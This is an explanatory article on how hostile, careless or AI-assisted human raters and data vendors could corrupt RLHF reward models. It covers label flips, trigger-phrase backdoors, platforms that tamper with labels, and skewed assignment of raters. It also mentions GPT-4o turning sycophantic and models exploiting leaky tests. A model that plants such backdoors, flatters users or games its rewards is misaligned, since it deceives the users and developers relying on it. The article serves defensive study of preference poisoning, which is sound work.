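# Whether malicious raters can corrupt reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how their work is checked

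## How human ratings shape a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write answers that people prefer. Developers show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and use their choices to adjust the model. This is practical because most people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write a rule for producing one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the primary way developers finetuned their language models before release.

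Raters, also called annotators or labellers in research papers, make the judgements, and the method relies on their good faith. One rater among several thousand might always mark the harmful answer as the better one. Whether the finished model learns that preference depends on what happens to each judgement between the rater's click and the last training step, so it helps to follow a single judgement through that process.

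### From a click to a score

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback into four stages, which developers often interleave. The first is supervised fine-tuning. A language model pretrained on large amounts of text can continue a document but converses poorly, so developers train it further on example conversations until it answers in the right form. The content of its answers is still unreliable at this point.

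Next, developers collect comparisons. Each comparison is a training item made up of a prompt, two answers written by a model, and a label showing which answer is better. Suppose the prompt asks how to get into a neighbour's locked car. Answer A declines and suggests asking the neighbour, while answer B gives working instructions. A rater asked to pick the more harmless answer should choose A. If a hostile rater chooses B instead, this is called a label flip.

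In the dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, which Rando and Tramèr used for their experiments, the same rater wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers. A malicious rater could therefore choose the prompt as well as the ranking. Rando and Tramèr point out that having different people do these tasks would be more robust. Anthropic's researchers had not explored this because one rater per prompt gave them good results.

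The labels then go into a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Rando and Tramèr built theirs from the fine-tuned language model, with an added output layer that produces the score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests:

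```
P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A - r_B)
sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))
```

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 0.5. If A scores two points higher than B, it is 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction.

Training the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each comparison the quantity to reduce, the loss, is

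```
loss = -log sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected)
```

In the locked car example, with A already two points ahead, an honest label gives a loss of about 0.13 and a flipped label a loss of about 2.13. A label moves the scores in proportion to one minus the probability that the reward model gave that label, so the honest label has a weight of 0.12 and the flipped one 0.88. On an easy pair like this, a flipped label therefore moves the scores about seven times as much as an honest one. The reward model normally corrects its mistakes this way, but the same process can introduce them just as well.

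Other raters' labels limit the effect of a false one. If a hundred raters judged this pair and one of them flipped the label, the loss would be lowest with A about 4.6 points ahead (the natural logarithm of 99), which is still a strong preference for A. But when a single rater labels each pair, only honest labels on other, similar pairs can counteract a flipped label.

The loss also has no term for who gave the label. Casper and colleagues present the standard formal description of feedback collection with a single human, whose judgements reflect a fixed set of desires plus random noise. The noise term describes a careless rater fairly well, but not a hostile one, whose errors all lean in the same direction. They acknowledge that the description departs from reality in several ways, and they list the compromise of individual raters among the method's open problems.

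### From a score to changed behaviour

In the last stage the language model writes new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Most of the experiments on bad ratings use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far any single update can move the model. The objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

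```
average of [ r(p, x) - β · log( π(x|p) / π_start(x|p) ) ]
```

where p is a prompt, x is an answer that the model in training has just written, π(x|p) is the probability that this model gives to the answer, and π_start(x|p) is the probability under the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the number β sets its strength. (Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Developers include the penalty because a reward model is trustworthy only on text that resembles what raters judged. Without it, training can find strange answers that score well and please nobody.

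The penalty also limits sabotage. In the exact solution to the objective, which PPO only approximates, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose β is 0.5 and the starting model writes the car-theft instructions once for every thousand refusals. If corrupted labels put the instructions one point ahead of the refusal, the model writes them about once for every 135 refusals. To make the two equally likely, the instructions would need a lead of about 3.5 points. Corrupted labels therefore change behaviour much only if they create a large lead or favour something that the starting model already does fairly often.

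Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. The derivation turns the exact solution around: if the best model follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the best model, and r equals β · log(π/π_start) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the language model itself:

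```
loss = -log sigmoid( β · log(π(chosen)/π_start(chosen))
                   - β · log(π(rejected)/π_start(rejected)) )
```

DPO trains the language model to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference point. In its basic form, it needs only the comparisons and no newly written answers. A flipped label therefore directly trains the language model to favor the wrong answer of the two the rater compared.

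### What a rater can and cannot reach

A reward model is useful because it generalises from the labels it trained on. During PPO it has to score a great many answers that no rater ever saw. The harmlessness data in Rando and Tramèr's experiments contained roughly 42,500 training comparisons. A seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on the honest version of those data gave the higher score to the answer people had preferred in 73% of test comparisons. Rando and Tramèr regard that as a strong result for difficult material, and it is on a par with the best published figures for the dataset. Even without malicious raters, then, the model's scores disagree with the human label about a quarter of the time.

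The reward model generalises from bad labels as well as good ones. Honest labels on car theft should also lower the scores of answers about burglary, while flipped labels may raise them. A single flipped label is about 0.002% of those 42,500 comparisons, and honest labels on similar answers will usually contradict it. If a rater flips a series of labels on a subject that few others rate, there are fewer honest labels to contradict them.

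In PPO, the reward model, rather than a rater, scores the answers on which the language model is trained. A hostile rater can influence those scores. In the set-up that Rando and Tramèr copied from Anthropic, the rater can also supply prompts, because the developers reuse raters' prompts in the PPO stage. But the rater cannot choose what the model writes in reply or mark a particular reply as good. For this reason, Rando and Tramèr expected RLHF to be harder to corrupt than plain supervised fine-tuning, where an attacker can write the exact text for the model to imitate.

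The separation is not complete. Casper and colleagues note that developers run RLHF iteratively, collecting new feedback as the model changes. Raters in a later round then judge answers from a partly trained model, so honest raters can mark down bad behavior that slipped in earlier, and a hostile rater can reward it. Ratings can also affect the language model before a reward model exists. Rando and Tramèr ran their supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers from the comparisons, including the flipped ones, so some harmful text went straight into the language model. They did this for simplicity and report that their attack also works when the fine-tuning data are clean.

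### Who the raters are in 2026

The first widely used chatbots relied on fairly small groups of contractors and on crowdworkers, people who take on short paid tasks online. Casper and colleagues collected what the laboratories had disclosed about these workers in 2022. About half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were aged 25 to 34. OpenAI had also selected people whose judgements agreed with those of its researchers, which helps check quality but also filters raters by opinion.

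Much of the work now runs through data companies that recruit professionals and supply them to the laboratories. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as such middlemen and reports that pay can reach $150 an hour or more for lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists. The tasks vary from project to project. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a former content marketer it calls Katya, who first joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". After that project stopped without warning, Mercor offered her another, with an introductory call due to start 45 minutes after she signed. In the second project, she assessed a chatbot's conversations with real users for tone and for how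 well it had followed instructions.

The reported sizes of these pools differ widely because they count different things. In November 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by Mercor's chief executive (Foody, 2026), put the company's network at more than five million experts. Far fewer are at work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. 凤凰网 also reports 30,000, but as a weekly figure.

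The payroll figure, at least, is plausible. Mercor's revenue in June 2026 was at an annual rate of $2 billion, and about two thirds of it goes to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At that rate, contractors receive about $3.7 million a day. Scale AI, a competitor, claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, but that figure too counts the people available, not those working.

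The number of people on a single project is more useful than any of these totals for estimating one rater's influence. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported, from leaked documents, that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and rate and critique the replies. A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported, from another internal document, that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. One person is a noticeable part of a team of a few hundred but a tiny part of a project with ten thousand. One contractor admitted to Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answers on purpose, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of others were also rating prompts.

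Ordinary users are also raters when a developer trains on their thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI disclosed in May 2025 that it had used such data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal in an update to its GPT-4o model. It had withdrawn the update within days because the model had become too flattering, and it thought the new signal had weakened the one that limited flattery. Each of these ratings covers only one answer, so the two-answer formula does not apply directly and developers need a different loss. Users also rate answers without training or a trial period. Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that cost would push companies towards free data from their users, and that these data could be biased or deliberately corrupted.

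### How much training still rests on comparisons

The leading laboratories rarely publish how many human comparisons they use to train a current model, or what share of the training signal comes from those comparisons. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models, but gave no quantities. According to documents from Project Lily, contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. Both are matters of tone and judgement, for which no simple automatic test exists. Cox's account shows that people still rate replies to change the model, but not whether OpenAI turns those ratings into comparisons for a reward model or uses them in some other way.

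AI companies still spend heavily on human work. 茄子 reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and that about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. But that money buys more than comparisons. According to 凤凰网, developers came to worry that chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were not reliable enough to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. The companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write strict criteria that could be used to check other work, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement.

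In 2026, human comparisons are one training signal among several, alongside AI feedback and automatically checked rewards. Their share probably differs a good deal between a model's coding skill and its manners. People are still involved when developers use written criteria instead, and someone who writes a bad criterion can affect every answer graded against it, not just the one comparison that a rater corrupts by flipping a label.

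## Which raters do harm, and what has been seen of them

Most published accounts of bad rating describe raters saving effort, and far fewer describe deliberate damage. Both lead to wrong labels, but the harm depends on which labels a rater gets wrong and what else the rater controls.

### Aims and powers

Suppose a hundred people judge the two answers about the neighbour's locked car, and ninety of them are honest and choose the refusal. If the other ten click at random, about five of them will also choose the refusal, and the result will be about 95 to 5. If the ten are saboteurs, they will all choose the other answer, and the result will be 90 to 10. On an easy pair like this, a saboteur produces about twice as many wrong labels as someone who clicks at random. A rater who wants to plant a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen word or phrase, the trigger)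 would choose the refusal here, because this prompt doesn't contain the trigger.

How much harm a rater can do also depends on whether they control the prompts. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that an attacker who can only flip labels is limited to a fixed set of comparisons. Such a rater has to wait for a useful pair to come up, while one who also writes the prompts can repeatedly choose a subject that few honest raters touch.

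| Kind of rater | Aim | Usual wrong labels | What the rater controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | To finish quickly | Mistakes on answers that take effort to judge | The label, and the prompt if the project has raters write prompts |
| Answering at random | To earn money without reading | About half of all labels, in no particular direction | Usually only the label |
| Using AI against the rules | To save effort | Whatever the chatbot gets wrong | The label, and any prompt or critique the task asks for |
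| Trolling | Amusement | Praise for offensive or absurd answers | Both, since members of the public start their own conversations |
| Sabotaging out of resentment | To make the model worse | The worst answer, on any subject | The label, and on some projects the prompt |
| Planting a backdoor | To make the model misbehave on cue | Only comparisons that contain the trigger | Both, unless someone else supplies the trigger |
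| A data company corrupting its clients' labels | To serve its own interests or a third party's | Any pattern it likes | Labels, often prompts, and who rates what |

Most of the entries in the last column depend on how the project is designed. A saboteur would have had more power among Anthropic's raters in 2022, who wrote their own prompts, than on OpenAI's Project Lily, where the conversations have already taken place.

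Careless raters can bias the data as well as add random noise to it. Casper and colleagues note that platforms often pay per example, which rewards cutting corners, and that different raters can make the same mistake. For instance, raters checking whether answers obey certain constraints may come to prefer evasive answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied raters who gave inconsistent answers and found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those raters may have been trying hard. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled view on questions about values, so they make up a preference when asked.

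In 2023, Casper and colleagues described how a malicious rater could plant a backdoor, using Anthropic's open-ended conversations as their example. A rater who can talk to the model about anything could repeatedly use a trigger phrase and prefer the harmful answer each time. They were unsure how feasible this was, though a similar attack had worked with very few examples on models trained to imitate written answers. They classed the problem as tractable, meaning developers could deal with it without giving up RLHF. Researchers have since planted such backdoors in experiments.

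Delayed sabotage means rating honestly during a trial period and dishonestly afterwards. A rater could plan this from the start, or join in good faith and turn later. A trainer writing in The Spinoff described a job in which the hourly rate suddenly dropped from $40 to $35 and the company reduced the amount of time it paid for in full. Two months after the writer joined, the company furloughed a popular team leader. Treatment like this could give a rater a grudge they didn't have when the trial ended. A trial period can't screen out either kind of rater, because both rate honestly during it.

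### What paid raters have admitted

The clearest first-hand account of sabotage comes from an unnamed contractor who spoke to Cox for 404 Media in September 2026. The contractor had worked on models for various AI companies, though Cox does not identify OpenAI as one of them. They sometimes chose the worst answer deliberately, and otherwise chose at random without paying attention. They had felt guilty about doing this kind of work at first, which suggests they objected to AI itself more than to their pay. They told Cox that it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse", according to the fuller quotation on Slashdot.

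This is one contractor's account, and Cox gives no figure for how many ratings the contractor corrupted. It is good evidence that sabotage happens, but it doesn't show how common sabotage is. The contractor doubted that it mattered, but was guessing, without being able to see the trained model.

There is much stronger evidence that raters use AI. Cox spoke to three other contractors, all on OpenAI projects, and two of them said that people had lost their jobs for it. One said that among thousands of workers there were "tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which referred to the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox spoke to, says that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI declined to comment on the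 dismissals.

Those are only the people who got caught. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an Albanian summary of a New Scientist investigation, says the magazine had reported in the summer that many people paid to train the most advanced models were using chatbots to do it. In passages reposted by a forum user called Infrapink, a worker under the name Alice says she feels no guilt and that only the "sloppiest" users get caught. Another, under the name Bob, says he used AI on his tasks at the training platform Outlier and was then promoted to a role catching others who did the same. A dishonest rater who becomes a reviewer can influence many people's labels.

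Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI* describes a 2023 Swiss experiment in which researchers hired 44 online workers and looked for signs of ChatGPT in their submissions. The researchers estimated that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work.

It is harder to say how much damage raters do to comparisons when they use a chatbot. A modern chatbot can often judge sensibly which of two answers is better, so the label may well be right. But it is no longer a human judgement, and if many raters ask the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes, and adding more raters will not cancel them out.

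The worst episode on record took place at Scale AI, a data company in which Meta bought a 49% stake for $14 billion. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises a report by Inc. magazine, based on internal documents, about Bulba Experts, a project Scale ran for Google. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors filled it with gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. The project was meant for experts, but a former queue manager said nobody checked their degrees. Many of the spammers still got paid, and some whom Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. The manager recalled that Scale's allocation staff once sent 800 spammers to a single team.

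Scale disputes the story and says it had safeguards to find and remove spam before anything reached a customer, so it is unknown what spam, if any, reached Google. In a passage that ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes, Inc. says only that the episode "raises the question" of whether workers without the required credentials had muddied Google's data. The spammers apparently wanted money, and no one in Landymore's account describes trying to make Google's model worse. A saboteur could have exploited the same weaknesses, though, and a person who can return under a new account after a ban can also repeat a trial period.

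Companies usually classify raters by the quality of their work and record little about their motives. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets in which Scale had marked thousands of contractors with labels such as "low quality" and "cheating". Other files named contractors whom Scale had banned by mistake, and anyone with the link could edit some of the documents. Anthropic's 2022 paper, quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), mentions banning "a small number" of raters for very poor data. Any of these people might have been lazy, confused or hostile, and a company that needs to clean its data has little reason to find out which.

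### Members of the public

Companies can choose their contractors, but they have less control over who rates a public chatbot. When Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022, any adult in the United States who accepted the terms could talk to it and mark its messages with a thumb up or down. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) hoped to improve the model from these conversations but expected some users to be hostile. Their example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users had got it to post racist messages. Tay shows that people will join in attacking a chatbot, but it did not use RLHF, so it does not show that they can corrupt a reward model. Meta chose to train BlenderBot 3 in large batches instead of updating it live.

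*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) estimates that around 30% of participants were hostile. In the data analysed in detail, 60,128 of 227,637 conversations (26%) counted as adversarial. A conversation met this definition if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which is a loose test, since two flagged messages were enough in a conversation of average length (about 23 messages). Xu and colleagues call the dividing line fairly arbitrary. The adversarial group includes people testing the chatbot's limits as well as people being abusive.

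To find out whether these users also gave false feedback, Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers vote on each of a sample of the chatbot's messages. The figures below are the percentages of messages that the workers considered good.

| User's reaction to the message | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumb up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Thumb down: inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
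| Thumb down: off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Thumb down: nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumb down: other | 71.1% | 65.9% |

Across all conversations, crowdworkers agreed with 89.7% of the thumbs up. They agreed with only about half of the thumbs down, weighting each reason by how often users gave it. A thumbs down was still informative. Workers judged 17.5% of the messages without a reaction to be bad, so a message with a thumbs down was about three times as likely to be bad.

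The two columns are closer than one might expect. The messages that adversarial users liked were slightly better than the ones they ignored, but they should have been worse if most of these users had been voting in bad faith. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback was probably genuine even in these conversations. The hostility was mainly in what people typed. Crowdworkers found 23% of the human messages in adversarial conversations inappropriate, against 4.8% in the others. Adversarial users also gave a thumbs up less often.

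Still, the public's ratings were less useful than paid ones. A reward model that Xu and colleagues trained on 94,428 user reactions judged 80.7% of test messages correctly. One trained on only 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%. The test may have favored the second model somewhat, since it used messages on which three annotators had agreed. Honest disagreement could also explain much of the gap, without any trolling.

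People other than trolls could also use this kind of access. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, describe a 2024 study by Bocheng Chen and colleagues in which the attackers are ordinary users. These users control the prompts from the outset and slip trigger words into them, knowing that the company may collect the conversations for training.

### When the company is hostile

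In Entezami and Naseh's own experiment, the attacker is the platform that handles the training rather than an individual rater. A client uploads honest comparisons to an RLHF tool to make a model less hateful. The tool contains a hidden classifier that detects comparisons about a chosen subject. If there are any, the tool flips some or all of their labels, trains the reward model on the altered data and then trains the language model with PPO. Clients working on other subjects get normal results, which makes the tool look trustworthy.

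Entezami and Naseh tested label flipping on 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, a quarter of which contained hate speech. Flipping a quarter of the hate speech comparisons, about 6% of the total, lowered one small reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 63.7%. Flipping all of them lowered it to 59.1%. A second reward model's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 65.6% and 63.4% respectively. A client who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss a drop of one or two points. But when Entezami and Naseh trained language models with the corrupted reward models and scored the answers with an uncorrupted one, the scores shifted, generally downwards, even at the lowest level of flipping.

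The language models were versions of GPT-2 with at most 762 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The size and shape of the shift varied between models. Entezami and Naseh used a reward model to judge the answers and say a large human evaluation would be more reliable. The experiment therefore makes the attack plausible but gives little idea of how strong it would be on a commercial model.

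A data company that sells labels could hide tampering even more easily than this platform. The platform's client still has the original comparisons and could check the altered ones against them, but a client who buys labels has no originals and would have to pay someone else to rate a sample again.

The company might be able to skew the ratings without falsifying any. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, studied what happens when every rater is honest but the organiser chooses who rates what. Suppose there are two answers to rate, one on health and one on politics, and two raters, each strict about a different one of those subjects. If each rates the answer on the subject they are strict about, both answers are more likely to be labelled "unsafe" than if the raters swap. Either way, each person does the same amount of work, and each answer gets the required number of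 raters from each demographic group.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on recorded judgements of chatbot safety from 104 people. They used each person's past judgements to predict how they would rate new answers, assigned the work to produce as many "unsafe" ratings as possible, and trained a small language model on the results. In one split of the data, the share of new answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe was 63 percentage points higher than with assignments that ignored past judgements. In another split, it was only 5 points higher. With a larger set of raters and answers, the estimated difference was 6 points, and the uncertainty range included zero. An organiser could therefore get a large effect but could not count on one. These models learned to score safety from single judgements, not from comparisons, and Liu and colleagues did not use them to train a chatbot. But a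 client who audited individual raters for dishonesty would find nothing wrong, because every label is sincere.

### Whether any released model has been corrupted

No hostile paid raters are publicly known to have corrupted a production model. The spam in Scale's project may never have reached Google's models. The ratings behind the flattering GPT-4o update came from ordinary users, and OpenAI did not blame sabotage.

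The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. Laboratories don't publish their raters' labels, so outsiders can't examine them. The contractors on OpenAI's projects spoke to Cox anonymously because they did not have permission to talk to the press, and CWA, an American trade union, says that restrictive non-disclosure agreements make data workers afraid to speak up. Even the laboratory might not know, because a model trained on flipped labels makes the sort of mistakes that models make anyway, and a backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger. To trace a fault to one rater, a developer would have to retrain the model without that person's labels and compare the two versions, which is expensive when there are thousands of raters.

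The absence of reports is stronger evidence against crude, widespread damage than against subtle, narrow damage. Hundreds of millions of people use the leading chatbots, and they would complain quickly if one began giving bad answers on every subject. They would probably not notice the effects of a few flipped labels on an obscure subject.

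## What scattered bad ratings do to training

The saboteur who spoke to Cox did not describe a particular target. The effect of scattered bad ratings on a reward model follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, and researchers have tested it in many experiments.

### How random flips weaken a preference

Suppose honest raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and someone then flips a share e of all labels at random. A now wins whenever an honest vote for A survives, or a flip turns a vote for B into one for A:

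```
observed preference = (1 - e)p + e(1 - p)
                    = 0.5 + (1 - 2e)(p - 0.5)
```

The second line is the same formula rearranged. Random flips move the preference towards an even split, multiplying its distance from 0.5 by 1 - 2e. Given enough data, a reward model learns a score gap equal to the logarithm of the observed odds. The table gives the results for a pair on which 90% of honest raters prefer A. The last column uses the exact solution to the PPO objective with β = 0.5, as in the car-theft example.

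| Share of labels flipped | Observed preference for A | Learned score gap | What training does to the odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | Multiplies them by 81 |
| 5% | 86% | 1.82 | Multiplies them by 38 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | Multiplies them by 8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | Nothing |
| 100% | 10% | -2.20 | Divides them by 81 |

The reward model learns to prefer the worse of two answers only when more than half the labels are wrong. Below that, it still prefers the better answer, but by a smaller margin. Someone who clicks at random gets about half their labels wrong, so if such people supply a tenth of the labels, their mistakes make up about 5% of the total.

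Scattered bad ratings weaken the clearest preferences most. If 99% of honest raters prefer a refusal, flipping 5% of labels cuts the score gap between the two responses from 4.60 to 2.77, and training multiplies the odds of refusing by about 250 instead of 9,800. If only 60% prefer one response, the same flips reduce the gap from 0.41 to 0.36.

All this assumes plenty of labels, because with few, chance alone can put the wrong answer ahead. On a close pair, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is ahead grows roughly as 1/(1 - 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels flipped. Compared with no flips, that is 1.2 times as many labels at 5% flips, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved a related result for DPO and similar methods. If good and bad examples form well-separated clusters,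 the trained model's error stays near zero until the flip rate comes close to one half. The gap between that flip rate and one half shrinks roughly as √(log N / N), where N is the number of comparisons. At exactly one half, the expected error is 50%. When they trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on mislabelled data, how fast accuracy fell depended on how separable the data were.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

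In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models from four base models of 350 million to seven billion parameters. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 instead of reversing, as the derivation predicts.

Those percentages understate the damage, because random guessing already scores 50%. The worst result came from a seven-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dataset, which kept 79% of its best accuracy. If that best accuracy was near the 73% that Rando and Tramèr reached on the harmlessness part of the dataset, the model fell to about 58% and lost most of its advantage over guessing.

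Flipped labels can also damage a reward model before its accuracy falls much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models with 86 million and two billion parameters on Anthropic's 160,800 training comparisons, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. At 10% flips, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but it disagreed with the model trained without flips on 11% of test pairs. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved at 16% flips for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Under the formula, the gap halves at 19% for a 90-to-10 preference and 25% for very close ones, which is between the two measured values.

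Wu then used each corrupted reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers that a language model had written to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the clean reward model. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption rose and vanished at 50%. Yet even the 50% model's scores for its own picks kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the process was working.

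Noise may hurt some subjects more than others. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing 25% of labels with random grades from a multi-level preference scale lowered a reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench test from 84.3% to 80.4%. Fewer than 25% of the labels were wrong, since a random replacement sometimes matches the original. Accuracy held up well on safety questions but fell more on reasoning and difficult conversations.

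### From reward models to behaviour

A weaker reward signal matters only if the language model ends up behaving worse. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured this with a 770-million-parameter language model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies. The researchers used a much larger reward model to label pairs of answers and treated its labels as correct. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels and trained the language model on the result with DPO. Finally, they used the large reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model.

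Below 30% noise, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the trained model won more than half the time, but it did harm at 50%.

PPO can amplify the errors that remain. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, mislabelled 25% of their comparisons and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model against the resulting reward models. With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, the reward model's score kept rising while quality, as judged by a larger reward model, eventually fell. Preventing this with a single reward model took a penalty weight of 0.2, which also held back much of the improvement. Random noise therefore does harm that the simple formula leaves out, because training pushes the language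 model towards answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

The halfway threshold also appears when automated tests do the marking. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, rewarding it according to test results that they randomly corrupted. They measured the tests' quality as the share of correct programs accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. If both kinds of error occur at the same rate e, this equals 1 - 2e, the factor in the derivation above. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems. Training with accurate tests raised that to 20.8%. Tests that accepted 20% of wrong programs and rejected 10% of correct ones raised it to 18.6%. With tests no better than chance, the model solved 13.4%. With tests slightly worse than chance, which accepted 60% of wrong programs and only half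 of the correct ones, it solved 0.16%.

Rad and colleagues argue that noise below the threshold affects how fast a model learns but not its final performance. Their runs were too short to confirm that models trained with noise catch up. They had also turned off the drift penalty, which by their own analysis would have stopped the collapse partway.

### Noise that is already there

Malicious flips come on top of ordinary disagreement. If a quarter of labels are already wrong, flipping 10% of all labels at random makes 30% wrong rather than 35%, because some of the flips correct wrong labels. A developer with noisy data starts closer to the steep part of the curve that Gao and colleagues found.

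It is hard to say how close. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noise. If 39% of the test labels were random errors, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of the labels, because no model can predict random errors. Wu's smaller model beat that even with 30% of its training labels flipped. Either the estimate is too high, or many of the supposed errors follow a pattern that a model can learn.

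Honest people do produce unstable labels. Wu asked 50 online workers to choose between answers from the same dataset, and they agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. On some trials, Wu then presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. The workers raised no objection in 91% of the 200 swaps, so a rater can't be relied on to notice that a recorded label is the opposite of the one they gave.

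### When errors share a subject or a direction

The formula applies to each subject separately, and a low overall rate can hide a very high rate on one subject. Suppose 1% of all labels are flipped, and they all fall on a subject that makes up 1% of the data. For that subject, e is 100%. A 90% preference for the better answer becomes 10%, and the score gap goes from 2.20 to -2.20. If the same number of flipped labels were spread evenly over the dataset, the gap would fall only to 2.11.

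Overall accuracy would hardly change. A reward model that had matched 73% of labels on every subject would match 27% on the inverted one, lowering its overall accuracy to about 72.5%. In practice, the inversion would probably be incomplete, because honest labels on neighbouring subjects also affect these scores. But half as many bad labels, 0.5% of the total, would be enough to cancel the preference if nothing else counteracted them.

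*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a similar pattern in training where weak software tests sometimes rewarded programs that should have failed. On average, the harm was too small to matter by a standard set in advance. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and it was concentrated on certain tasks that could be predicted beforehand. The paper concludes that averages are "the wrong resolution" for checking rewards. The gaps in these tests were accidental, and a person choosing where to put the errors could concentrate them further.

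Bad ratings can also consistently favor one answer. Suppose 55% of honest raters prefer A to B. If one rater in ten always votes for B, A's share falls to 49.5% and the order reverses. Random flips would have to affect more than half of the votes to reverse it, because they change votes for both answers. Collecting more labels from the same mixture of raters would just make the reward model more certain of the wrong order.

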